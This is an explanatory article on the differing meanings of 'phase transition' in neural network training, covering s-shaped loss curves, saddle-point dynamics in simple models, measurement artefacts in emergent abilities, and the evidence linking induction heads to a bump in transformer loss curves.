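# What "phase transition" means in deep learning: s-shaped loss curves and claims about mechanism

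## What "phase transition" can mean, and the terms needed

In physics, a phase transition occurs when a material changes from one state to another as an outside condition passes a critical value, as when water boils or a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Neural network researchers have borrowed the term. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function does some task well. Networks often improve slowly and steadily, but sometimes one makes almost no progress for a long time and then improves a great deal within a short stretch of training. Papers often call such a sudden improvement a phase transition.

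Authors use "phase transition" to make claims of very different strength. Some mean only that a plotted curve falls steeply. Others mean that the network's inner workings changed in an identifiable way, or that the change meets a physicist's definition. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can't tell from the term alone which one an author is making.

### The exchange of October 2023

The ambiguity came up in October 2023, when Timaeus, a new AI safety research organisation, introduced itself in a forum post titled "Announcing Timaeus". Its main programme, developmental interpretability, studies the structure of networks by following how it forms during training. The key idea is that phase transitions organise learning. If researchers could detect and locate these transitions, they might build evaluations that help prevent dangerous capabilities from developing. The post also included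 the strongest critique Timaeus knew of. Timaeus treated the existence of phase transitions in network training as established, but left open how common they are and whether they make a good target for safety work.

A commenter asked whether the part that the post treated as settled had been established for networks other than toy models, which are small networks on artificial tasks that researchers build in order to analyse them. The commenter knew of many s-shaped loss curves in larger networks, but of no case that was clearly a phase transition in the physicists' sense. The example was the induction head, a type of component in language models, whose formation probably does produce an s-shaped curve in some cases. The commenter doubted that this had anything to do with a change in the minima of some energy, which the physical definition seemed to require, and suspected that the curve appears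 because several components have to be learned together, which can produce an s-shape without any such change. The commenter was not very familiar with the notion the post relied on, and accepted that real phase transitions occur in toy models.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who established the research agenda behind Timaeus, replied that the answer depends on what one means by "established". He distinguished two kinds of transition, using terms from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote. In a dynamical transition, training moves from the influence of one critical point of the loss to that of another. In a Bayesian transition, the most probable region of weights given the data changes when the dataset passes a critical size. Murfet knew of no agreed formal definition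 of dynamical transitions in the deep learning literature. He wrote that the existence of Bayesian transitions in non-toy networks "is not established yet", but he thought one could be reasonably confident of it, based on the toy model in his own paper and another group's work on modular addition. His team was still studying larger systems and had no results ready to share.

The commenter was right on the strict reading, at least at that date. The sentence in the post is much easier to defend on the dynamical reading, and the two agreed that some toy cases clearly qualify. The commenter wanted authors to say whether they mean "s-shaped loss curves" or something more precise, including when they cite other people's work. The commenter added that people who write "phase transition" have often observed only the shape of a curve, and that a mechanistic claim needs additional evidence.

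### Training, and ways to look inside a network

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's predictions are. For a language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment in a text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that word a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Researchers average this loss over many words.

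In each training step, the training program computes the loss on a small batch of examples, works out which direction to move each weight to lower that loss, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. The gradient lists how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight increases, and the whole procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A run can take thousands or millions of steps. The gradient is zero at a critical point, so steps near one become very small and training can stay there for a long time.

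A loss curve plots the loss against the training step. The curve is called s-shaped when the loss stays nearly flat, falls quickly and then flattens again, although strictly it is a backwards S because the loss goes down. During training, researchers save copies of all the network's weights, called checkpoints, at chosen steps to examine later. The spacing of the checkpoints limits what they can learn. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a change that took 50 steps can look identical to one that took 900.

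Most of the language models discussed here are transformers, networks built largely from components called attention heads. At each position in a text, an attention head divides its attention among the positions it can read from, which in a language model are the current one and those before it. It then carries over information from each of those positions in proportion to its share of attention. One head might attend mostly to the preceding word, another to an earlier occurrence of the current word. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

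Where a head attends suggests what it does, but ablation gives causal evidence. The experimenter removes or overwrites a component, then runs the network again to see what it can no longer do. According to a course page by the Bau Lab, a university research group, repeating these measurements over training can reveal when particular heads form, from their attention patterns, and when a component becomes necessary, from the effect of ablating it. A large drop in performance after ablation shows that the network depends on the component, but not what the component computes. If other parts of the network can take over a component's job, ablating it may barely reduce performance, even though the component normally does that job.

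### A magnet at its critical temperature

Each atom in a bar of iron acts as a tiny magnet. Neighbouring atoms tend to line up, but heat disrupts this alignment. Below about 770 °C, the atoms in a given region mostly point the same way. Above that temperature, their directions cancel out. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies to move the system from one phase to the other. The net alignment, or magnetisation, is the order parameter, whose value indicates which phase the iron is in.

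The simplest textbook model has each atom respond to the average alignment *m* of all the others, with *m* between −1 and 1. In equilibrium, *m* must then satisfy

*m* = tanh(*m* · *T*c / *T*),

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *T*c its critical value. For temperatures above *T*c the only solution is *m* = 0. Below *T*c two more solutions appear, one positive and one negative, and the magnet settles into one of them. At 10% below the critical temperature the alignment is about 0.53, at 1% below it is 0.17, and at 0.1% below it is about 0.05. It reaches zero exactly at *T*c and stays there. Nothing jumps, but the curve has a corner at *T*c, where its slope changes from infinitely steep to flat. Physicists call this a second-order transition. In a first-order transition the order parameter does jump: when water boils at ordinary pressure, its density falls by a factor of more than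 a thousand, with no stable state in between.

A crossover can look much like a phase transition on a plot. An external magnetic field keeps some of the iron's atoms aligned at any temperature, so the magnetisation fades smoothly through the region where it would otherwise have a corner. The fading can be fast if the field is weak, but it remains smooth however large the piece of iron is, which distinguishes a crossover from a phase transition.

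The qualification about size matters because no finite system has a strictly sharp transition. In statistical physics, the probability of an arrangement of atoms with energy *E* is proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *T* is temperature and *k* is a constant. Any average quantity is therefore a ratio of two sums, each with one such term for every possible arrangement. For *N* atoms that can each point up or down, each sum has 2^*N* terms, which is a finite number. Every term varies smoothly with temperature, and the sum in the denominator is never zero, so the average also varies smoothly. A true jump or corner can appear only in the limit where *N* grows without bound. A visible piece of iron has something like 10²³ atoms, so the rounding of the corner is far too small to measure. A model with 50 atoms would show a visibly rounded curve, which could not by itself distinguish a phase transition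 from a crossover. To distinguish them, one has to repeat the measurement at several sizes and check whether the change keeps getting sharper as the system grows.

Applying these ideas to neural networks is harder than the shared vocabulary suggests. "Size" might mean the number of weights, the amount of data or the length of the inputs, and an author has to choose. The horizontal axis of a loss curve also differs from a temperature axis. A physicist sets a temperature, lets the iron settle, takes a reading and moves on to the next temperature. A loss curve plots training steps, so it follows a single network while it is still changing, as if the physicist had taken readings continuously while one bar cooled.

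The Bayesian notion of a phase transition uses dataset size as a control parameter in the proper sense. Each number of samples has a posterior, the probability distribution over weights given that much data, and the question is how the posterior changes as the number grows. In his reply, Murfet classed the Bayesian transition as first-order in the sense of statistical physics, if the posterior is identified with the distribution that physicists use for energies. He placed the dynamical transition in the theory of dynamical systems.

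### Four readings

An author who reports a phase transition in a neural network may be making any of these claims:

1. *A steep curve.* The claim concerns a measurement and nothing behind it. One would have to observe a plateau, a quick change and a second plateau, on a stated axis and with enough measurements inside the change to see its shape. The Bau Lab's instructions for identifying a phase transition begin at this level, with a sharp gradient in a tracked metric, although several of the metrics on its list describe the network's internals.

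2. *A change of internal structure.* This is a mechanistic claim. One would have to identify the component or circuit, show from checkpoints that it was absent before the change and present after it, and show by ablation that the new behaviour depends on it.

3. *A dynamical transition.* One would have to show that the weights spent time near one critical point of the loss and then came under the influence of another. Two plateaus are the clearest sign. Murfet cautioned that larger systems may have no clear plateau, and there the case has to rest on something other than the look of the curve.

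4. *A phase transition in the physicist's sense.* One would have to name a control parameter and an order parameter, and show that the order parameter jumps or has a corner in the limit of large size, either by deriving that limit or by measuring a change that sharpens as the system grows. The Bayesian phase transition is an instance: there, the bulk of the posterior has to move from one region of weights to another at a critical number of samples.

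A phase transition in the physicist's sense need not involve training time. The October 2023 commenter mentioned toy models whose fully trained configuration changes abruptly as the experimenter varies a setting of the problem. In a plot of this change, each point comes from a separate trained network.

### Where the readings come apart

The four readings are partly independent. If the loss falls steeply, some weights must have changed, but the change inside the model need not have been sudden or amount to a circuit anyone could identify.

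The choice of metric can make a curve look steeper. Suppose that an answer is 20 symbols long and counts as correct only if every symbol is right, and that errors on different symbols are independent. A network that gets each symbol right 80% of the time then scores about 1%. At 90% per symbol it scores 12%, and at 99% it scores 82%. The underlying skill may have improved steadily while the reported accuracy rose sharply. Plotting training steps on a logarithmic scale, as many papers do, can have a similar effect. A drop that lasts from step 10,000 to step 20,000 takes up half of a 20,000-step run, but on a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1 it fills only the last 7% of the width and looks abrupt.

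Structure can also change while the curve stays smooth. The loss is an average over all predictions, so an ability that matters for few of them barely changes it. If a new circuit lowers the loss by 1 on one word in 200, the average falls by 0.005, which is easy to miss on a curve that starts near 10 and ends near 3. Many such changes at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Some changes don't affect the loss at all, because different settings of the weights can give exactly the same outputs, and training may drift from one to another.

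Filan (2024), in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview, asked Murfet whether phase transitions are relevant to real deep learning or only a curiosity of Bayesian theory. Filan's reason for doubt was that the loss of a large language model mostly just goes down, without sitting at one level and then dropping to the next. Murfet called the question very reasonable and said that his own group had also been sceptical a year earlier. They had since found distinct stages in the training of a language model with about three million weights, and most of these stages were not visible in the loss curve. He said that without the other measurements, a story built on the curve's small bumps would have felt like "tea leaf reading".

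A phase transition in the Bayesian sense also need not match one in the dynamical sense. The posterior describes which weights are probable given a certain amount of data, whether or not anyone trains a network. SGD follows one path through the weights, and that path need not visit the regions of high posterior probability, or visit them in the same order. Murfet told Filan that inferring stages in training from jumps in the posterior has no rigorous justification at present. The jumps suggest which stages to look for, and experiments then have to show whether those stages occur. He also said that nobody yet knew whether the predicted phases matter for very large models, although he thought there was a reasonable case that they do.

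## Learning a rank-one matrix: an s-shaped curve without a jump

The October 2023 commenter suspected that s-shaped curves appear because a network has to learn several components together. Two alignment researchers had described this idea in a 2022 forum post and called it multi-component learning. Their main example is learning a rank-one matrix, a table in which each row and each column has a number and every entry is the product of its row's number and its column's number, as in a multiplication table. The simplest version of the problem can be solved by hand, and the solution is a smooth function whose graph has a plateau, a steep fall and a second plateau.

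### One number, then a product of two

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number *â*, which should match a target *a*, and the loss is ½(*a* − *â*)². If the steps are very small, gradient descent behaves like a continuous process, known as gradient flow, and time *t* can stand for the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Then

d*â*/d*t* = *a* − *â*.

The gap closes at a rate proportional to its size, so the loss falls as e^(−2*t*) and halves about every 0.35 units of time. It falls fastest at the start, with no plateau. A vector (a list of numbers) behaves the same way because its loss is a sum of separate terms, each with one adjustable number.

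Now let the model's output be a product *s* = *xy* of two adjustable numbers, with a positive target *σ* and the loss ½(*σ* − *s*)². The factors change at the rates

d*x*/d*t* = *y*(*σ* − *xy*) and d*y*/d*t* = *x*(*σ* − *xy*).

Both rates are proportional to the remaining error, as before, but each is also proportional to the other factor. If *y* is 0.001, then *x* moves at a thousandth of the speed that the error alone would give it. Each factor changes slowly while the other is small, and growth in either one speeds up the other.

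The algebra is easiest if the two factors start out equal and positive, since they then stay equal. In that case *s* = *x*², and

d*s*/d*t* = 2*x* · d*x*/d*t* = 2*x*²(*σ* − *s*) = 2*s*(*σ* − *s*).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards the limit of its food supply. Its solution is an s-shaped curve, and the time needed to get from a starting value *s*₀ to a later value *s* is

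*t* = (1/2*σ*) · ln[ *s*(*σ* − *s*₀) / (*s*₀(*σ* − *s*)) ].

For a target of *σ* = 1, the formula gives these times:

| Starting value of *s* | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% | From 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 2.20 |
| 0.000001 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 | 2.20 |
| 0.000000000001 | 12.72 | 13.82 | 14.91 | 2.20 |

In this model, starting from smaller weights lengthens the plateau but does not change how fast the loss then falls, which depends on the target.

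The plateau ends without any special event. While *s* is small, the equation is approximately d*s*/d*t* = 2*s*, so *s* grows by a factor of about 7.4 in every unit of time, right from the start. The loss barely changes during this growth because going from one millionth to one thousandth still leaves *s* far from 1. At *s* = 0.01 the loss is still 0.490, compared with 0.500 for an output of zero. A plot of the logarithm of *s* would show a straight line through the whole plateau, with no visible change where the loss begins to drop.

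Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, had derived the same logistic equation for deep linear networks. These networks have several layers with no nonlinear function between them, so a single matrix could replace the whole network. Training is still nonlinear, because the output depends on products of weights from different layers. They split a task into modes, independent patterns of correlation between inputs and outputs, each with its own strength. From suitable starting weights, every mode follows its own logistic curve, and the time it takes is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. A task with modes of very different strengths therefore gives a loss curve with several steps.

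The formula is exact only when the starting weights keep the modes from interfering with one another. To see how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 features. They also trained a nonlinear network, with tanh in its hidden layer. The logistic curves approximated both reasonably well, although they caution that the match for the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

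### Higher ranks and a simplified attention head

The forum post works with vectors rather than single numbers. The target matrix has entries *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, and the model builds its own version from two learned vectors *ã* and *b̃*. The first of them changes according to

d*ã*/d*t* = (*b* · *b̃*) *a* − |*b̃*|² *ã*,

and the equation for *b̃* has the same form. The first term adds some of the correct vector *a*, in proportion to the overlap between *b* and *b̃*. The second term shrinks whatever *ã* currently contains. At the start the shrinking wins, because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular: two random vectors of length 1 in 100 dimensions typically have an overlap of only about 0.1.

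The loss of this model first falls as the random initial guess decays, because a random guess is worse than outputting zero everywhere. The scalar calculation doesn't have this stage. The loss then stalls near that of an all-zero output while the correct components of both vectors are still small. As those components reinforce each other, the loss falls again along an s-shaped curve. The post's simulations show the same sequence.

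A rank-*k* matrix is a sum of *k* rank-one matrices, so a model needs *k* pairs of vectors to learn it. With 100-dimensional vectors, the two researchers found the same pattern at rank 10, with a longer plateau. At rank 100, the highest possible, the plateau disappeared, and the loss went from an exponential fall straight into a slow power-law decline. Their explanation was that a hundred random starting vectors already point in nearly every direction, so each part of the target gets a useful gradient from the beginning. Different vectors also learn at different rates, which makes the transition more gradual.

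This explanation fits the rank-100 result better than the rank-10 one. The post concludes that plateaus get longer as the rank falls, but its plateau was longer at rank 10 than at rank one. The size of the starting weights must also matter. According to Saxe and colleagues' equation, a full-rank target learned from tiny weights would still begin with a plateau, because every mode has to grow from near zero.

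The post's last example is a simplified attention head. A real head uses two matrices to determine where it attends and two to determine what information it carries over. The example leaves out the step that turns scores into shares of attention, and it uses an artificial loss that is low only if all four matrices are close to their targets. The useful part of each matrix's gradient is multiplied by a factor that measures how well the other pair matches its target. This factor starts near zero and can be negative, and when it is negative, the gradient pushes the matrix away from its target. The post argues that training should still find a solution after some delay, because flipping the signs of two matrices together changes nothing, so many settings solve the task equally well. In a rank-two simulation, the loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly. The argument for the attention head is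 much looser than the logistic derivation, and the simplified head lacks the text and surrounding network of a real one.

Whether a plateau appears also depends on the training method. In the comments, one of the two researchers reported that most of the patterns stayed the same with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. At rank 100, however, a plateau seemed to return in every example tried. It coincided with temporary bumps in how well the learned vectors matched the target, perhaps because several vectors were competing to represent the same part of it. These results come from a few informal runs, and a commenter warned against reading much into single runs. The same researcher also replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, the type of loss used for language models, and got two plateaus at rank two. The task is the same in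 all of these variants, so a smooth curve is poor evidence that a task has only one component.

The post left open whether some s-shaped curves have nothing to do with multiple components, and whether some low-rank tasks with multiple components produce no s-shape. The derivation gives one sufficient cause of the shape, but showing that this cause produced the curve in a given network would require separate evidence. The idea has nevertheless served as a rival explanation of the stages that developmental interpretability researchers reported in small language models.

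### Escaping a saddle point

The two-factor model also fits a stricter sense of "phase transition" than a steep curve. The origin, *x* = *y* = 0, is a critical point because both rates of change are zero there, and it is specifically a saddle point because the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. When *σ* = 1, the loss is 0.5 at the origin, 0.490 at *x* = *y* = 0.1, and 0.510 at *x* = 0.1 and *y* = −0.1. Training that starts near the origin stays there for a while, then leaves along the downhill direction and settles where *xy* = 1. In the vector version, the weights first shrink towards the saddle and then leave it.

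So the s-shaped curve in this model is a dynamical transition from the saddle at the origin to the solutions where *xy* = 1. It is hard to think of a formal definition of "dynamical transition" that would exclude it. Still, *s* is a smooth function of time for any starting value above zero, and nobody has varied a control parameter.

More factors make the waiting time much longer. Saxe and colleagues extend their equation to networks with any number of layers. For a product of three equal factors it becomes

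d*s*/d*t* = 3*s*^(4/3)(*σ* − *s*).

With three factors, *σ* = 1 and a start of *s* = 0.001, *s* reaches the halfway point at *t* ≈ 9.1, compared with 3.45 for two factors. From a start of 0.000001, it reaches that point at about 99, compared with 6.9. The rise from 10% to 90% still takes only about 2.0 units of time. The third factor makes a long plateau and a quick fall in the loss even easier to produce, although the equation is just as smooth.

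*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves a similar rule for networks with smooth nonlinear functions between their layers. In its setup, the first *r* layers start with weights of a small size *ε*, and the other layers start at ordinary size. As *ε* shrinks, the time to escape the saddle doesn't grow for *r* = 1, grows as ln(1/*ε*) for *r* = 2, and grows as 1/*ε*^(*r*−2) for *r* of 3 or more. The first two cases correspond to the single number and the product of two numbers. The total number of layers affects only the constant factor. The escape time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the average correlation between the inputs and the target.

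This result covers only the first escape, under gradient flow, in a network with a single output, and it requires that correlation to be positive. Within these limits, Rawal and DeWeese find that a target made of several nonlinear features need not produce several steps. The features all contribute to one growing signal, and the network leaves the saddle once. Counting the drops in a loss curve could therefore underestimate how many features the network has started to learn.

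Other networks pass near several saddles in turn, a pattern known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured that a deep linear network with very small starting weights passes near saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a solution. They proved a theorem about the passage from the first saddle to the second and supported the rest of the conjecture with numerical experiments.

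Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, described the full path for a simpler network, in which each coefficient of a linear regression is a product of two weights. In one of their examples, the two coefficients jump from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6) and finally to (−0.2, 2). The first coefficient becomes positive, returns to zero and then becomes negative, which shows that a later stage of training can undo what an earlier stage learned.

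The jumps in this result are real only in a limit. In the table above, the rise from 10% to 90% keeps the same length while the plateau grows as the start gets smaller. If each run is plotted on an axis that ends when it reaches 90%, the rise fills 48% of the width for a start of 0.001, 27% for a start of one millionth and 15% for a start of one trillionth. Pesme and Flammarion speed up time by the logarithm of the inverse starting scale, and prove that the path becomes a true sequence of jumps as that scale goes to zero. This resembles the large-size limit in physics, where a rounded corner becomes sharp. But here the limit is in the size of the starting weights, and the horizontal axis is still training time rather than a condition that an experimenter sets and holds.

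Two of these papers use "phase transition" for changes much closer to the physicist's sense than the steps in the loss, since each has a control parameter, a threshold and an infinite limit. Jacot and colleagues apply it to a change that occurs as the number of units per layer, *w*, goes to infinity. They set the variance of the starting weights to *w*^(−*γ*). When *γ* is below 1, training starts very close to a best solution and far from any saddle. When *γ* is above 1, it starts close to a saddle and far from any best solution. Saxe and colleagues apply the term to a change that occurs at a critical value of the gain, a number that multiplies the signal at every layer of a nonlinear network. Below the critical gain, the signal dies out as it passes through more layers, and above it the signal persists indefinitely.

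The evidence gets weaker as networks become more realistic. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, 2025) approximates the staircase-shaped loss of two-layer networks as alternating plateaus, where inactive neurons slowly turn towards useful directions, and drops, where those neurons quickly grow. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers a framework that also includes convolutional networks (common in image recognition) and attention. But *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists as an open problem whether saddle-to-saddle dynamics persist throughout training, especially in deeper networks. A drop in a realistic transformer's loss may also be an escape from a saddle, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, consider the link between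 specialising attention heads and saddle-to-saddle dynamics not yet fully established.

### Steepness that comes from the measure

In the two-factor model, the measured quantity itself rises steeply. A curve can also be steep because of how an experimenter scores the output, as in the earlier example of the 20-symbol answer. Suppose an answer has ten tokens (words or word fragments), a model gives each correct token the same probability, and the tokens are independent. The table compares an all-or-nothing score with the loss per token:

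| Probability of each correct token | Chance that all ten are right | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The loss per token falls by 0.18 between the first two rows, but the all-or-nothing score barely changes. Between the last two rows, the loss falls by only 0.10, but the score rises from 0.35 to 0.90.

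This effect was central to a dispute over emergent abilities, skills that larger language models seem to gain suddenly. Wei and colleagues reported such abilities in 2022. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness was an artefact of discontinuous measures. The share of exactly correct answers can change abruptly while the probability behind those answers improves smoothly. In a review of the dispute, Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported cases. They cite work from 2024 to 2026 that found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the losses on individual examples and in internal representations.

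Some of the evidence in the survey follows single predictions through training. Chang and colleagues (2024) recorded learning curves for a million held-out tokens in five training runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly, at consistent points across the runs. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways, and some groups corresponded to concepts the model learned abruptly. The overall loss curve showed no sudden change at those times. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain either finding, because the loss on a token is continuous.

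The two-factor model is a theoretical example of the same point. Its *s* is continuous, yet goes from 10% to 90% of its target in a small part of a long run. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) build a related model in which each skill has its own strength. They derive formulas for how new skills emerge with more training time, more data or a larger model. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying such simple models first, compares their model with a two-layer nonlinear network on an artificial task with many separate skills. Once calibrated on the first skill, the model captured how the later ones emerged.

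These results weaken the general claim that sharp changes come only from how performance is measured. They don't settle every case in the original dispute, which was about comparisons between separately trained models of different sizes rather than changes within one training run. Barez and colleagues also leave open which sudden changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

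### What a claim about a curve needs

Even an author who claims only that a curve is s-shaped has to rule out that the shape comes from how the results were plotted. All-or-nothing scoring, for example, can produce an s-shape, and the author can check for this by plotting a continuous measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, next to the score. If only the score changes sharply, the claim applies only to the score.

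The choice of time axis can also create a plateau. The loss curve of the single-number model at the start of this section has no plateau on a linear axis, but it has one on a logarithmic axis. The loss is down by 10% at *t* ≈ 0.05 and by 90% at *t* ≈ 1.15. On a logarithmic axis from 0.001 to 100, the first third of the plot is therefore almost flat, the main fall takes up about a quarter of the width, and the rest is flat again. On a linear axis over the same range, the whole fall is a steep drop at the left edge. An author should show both axes, or at least state which one the claim refers to. The choice also matters for BERT, a real language model discussed below.

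The checkpoints also have to be close enough together to show the shape of the fall in loss. In the two-factor model with a start of 0.000001 and a step size of 0.001, *s* is about 2% of its target at step 5,000 and 99.8% at step 10,000, so checkpoints every 5,000 steps would miss the rise. Checkpoints every 500 steps would include four or five readings during the rise, enough to show that it is gradual.

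Several runs are necessary too, each with a different random seed (the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data). In the two-factor model, a starting value ten times smaller delays the fall in loss by about 1.15 units of time, so the loss can drop at different times in runs that differ only in their starting weights. It is better to plot these runs separately, because their average is less steep than any single run and can show an intermediate step that no run went through. For language models, Barez and colleagues cite work from 2025 which found that capabilities generally emerge at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differed substantially.

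## Induction heads: a bump in the loss and a change in attention

The October 2023 commenter used induction heads as the example of a doubtful phase transition. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) calls them "a standard reference point" for claims about sudden change during training. Language models with at least two attention layers show a small bump in their loss curve early in training, and induction heads appear at about the same time. The evidence that the heads cause the bump is good for small models and much weaker for large ones.

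### How an induction head works

In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, the best guess for the next token is C, because C followed B the first time. At the second B, an induction head attends to C and raises the model's probability that C comes next.

The hard part is attending to the right position. A head compares a query, a list of numbers computed at the current position, with a key computed at each position it can read from. It gives more attention where the two match better. In the first layer, the key at C contains no information about the token before it, so the head has no way to pick out C as the token that followed B. Two heads in different layers can solve this together:

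1. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The position of C then also carries the information that B came before it.
2. The *induction head*, in a later layer, computes its keys from this copied information and its query from the current token, B. The two match at C, so the head attends to C and copies it towards the output.

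The rule works for any tokens, including combinations that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's probability. The definition doesn't specify a mechanism. In GPT-2, an older language model, they saw evidence of a different mechanism, in which the first head copies the position of the earlier B and the second attends to the next position. An ordinary transformer with a single attention layer can't form either version.

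### The bump and what coincides with it

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, with one training run for each. The small models have one to six layers. Some have only attention layers, and others also have MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. The full-scale models have between 13 million and 13 billion weights.

The argument relies mostly on two scores. The in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. It is negative when the extra context helps, and more negative the more it helps. The prefix-matching score measures a single head's attention while the model reads 25 random tokens repeated four times. It is the average share of attention that the head gives to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token.

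In every model with more than one layer, both scores change abruptly in the same window. The in-context learning score grows in size from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 in loss means the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Olsson and colleagues put the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, although they give 1 to 3 billion in their details on the small models. For the large models, the window comes perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training.

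The loss falls more steeply in the same window, which produces the bump. Olsson and colleagues report that this is the only part of the curve where the fall speeds up instead of slowing down. The one-layer models have no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. The bump is a weak example of an s-shaped loss curve, because the loss is already falling before it begins. Murfet gave it as an example of a transition without a clear plateau. More than one thing may also change when only a single bump is visible. In the three-million-weight language model that Murfet described to Filan, the formation of induction heads is one stage among several.

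Losses on individual tokens give more information about what changed. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* from before and after the window. The models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This suggests that the models had developed a tendency to copy, since a general improvement at predicting text would not make "Potter" harder to predict.

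Olsson and colleagues discuss several other possible explanations for the coincidence in time. One is that models may be learning a general ability to combine heads from different layers at this point, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve the in-context learning score. The timing is also known only coarsely for the full-scale models, which have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, taken at doubling numbers of steps. For the four smaller ones, just one snapshot falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, at about 4.3 billion.

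The training schedule may also have contributed to the bump, at least in the small models. Their learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the bump at 1 to 3 billion. But the one-layer models had the same schedule and no bump, so the schedule can't cause the bump on its own.

### Removing heads, and changing when they can form

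Olsson and colleagues also ablated every head in every snapshot of their small models. For each ablation, they ran the model once to record where all the heads attended, then again with one head's output set to zero and the recorded attention held fixed. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training.

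They also connected the ablations to the bump. For each of 10,000 tokens, they listed how much the loss had changed over the window and how much it changed when they removed a given head. Removing an induction head moved the losses in roughly the opposite direction to the change over the window, partly undoing what the model had gained.

This is strong evidence about what the model gained, but it doesn't show that the formation of the heads caused the change in the curve. An ablation tests a network that is already trained, but the causal question is what would happen in a training run where the head never formed or formed at another time. The network might learn the same skill another way and show the same bump. An ablation also can't show what delayed the skill. In the two-factor model, setting either *x* or *y* to zero after training destroys the output, but neither result explains why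 the loss stayed flat for so long. Repeating the ablation at every snapshot shows when the network depends on a head, but as Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues argue in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), even this is only correlational evidence about how training unfolds.

The "smeared key" experiment comes closer, because it intervenes before training starts. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key is a mixture of the usual key *k* at that position and the one before:

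new key at position *j* = *σ*(*α*) · *k*ⱼ + (1 − *σ*(*α*)) · *k*ⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own *α*, which the function *σ* converts to a number between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A B, the key at C now includes information about B from the first layer on, so an induction head can work without a previous-token head. With this change, a one-layer model showed the sudden improvement and a two-layer model showed it earlier than before, as we would expect if induction heads cause it.

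The result also counts against the idea that models are learning to combine layers in general. A one-layer model with smeared keys improved abruptly even though it had no second attention layer to combine with. The experiment is limited, though, because smeared keys give every head access to pairs of neighbouring tokens, which could help with things other than induction, and because Olsson and colleagues present smeared-key models with only one and two layers. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and they allow that larger models may also use other mechanisms.

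They rate each kind of evidence for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence in time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No ablations |

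"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its best evidence as causal for the small models and correlational for the large ones. Ablation is harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, because removing a head can disrupt an MLP layer even if the head played no part in what that layer computes. The paper does not ablate heads in the full-scale models, where the compute needed for a full set of ablations grows faster than model size.

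These ratings are about in-context learning, which is a broader subject than the bump. Olsson and colleagues also think the evidence for the heads' role is stronger for the time of the bump than for the end of training. The in-context learning score stays near 0.4 after the bump, but the mechanisms behind it could still change.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses the term "phase change" and loosely compares the change to ice melting. It names no control parameter and examines no limit of large size, so its claim is about mechanism, and for small models it provides the evidence such a claim needs.

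### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

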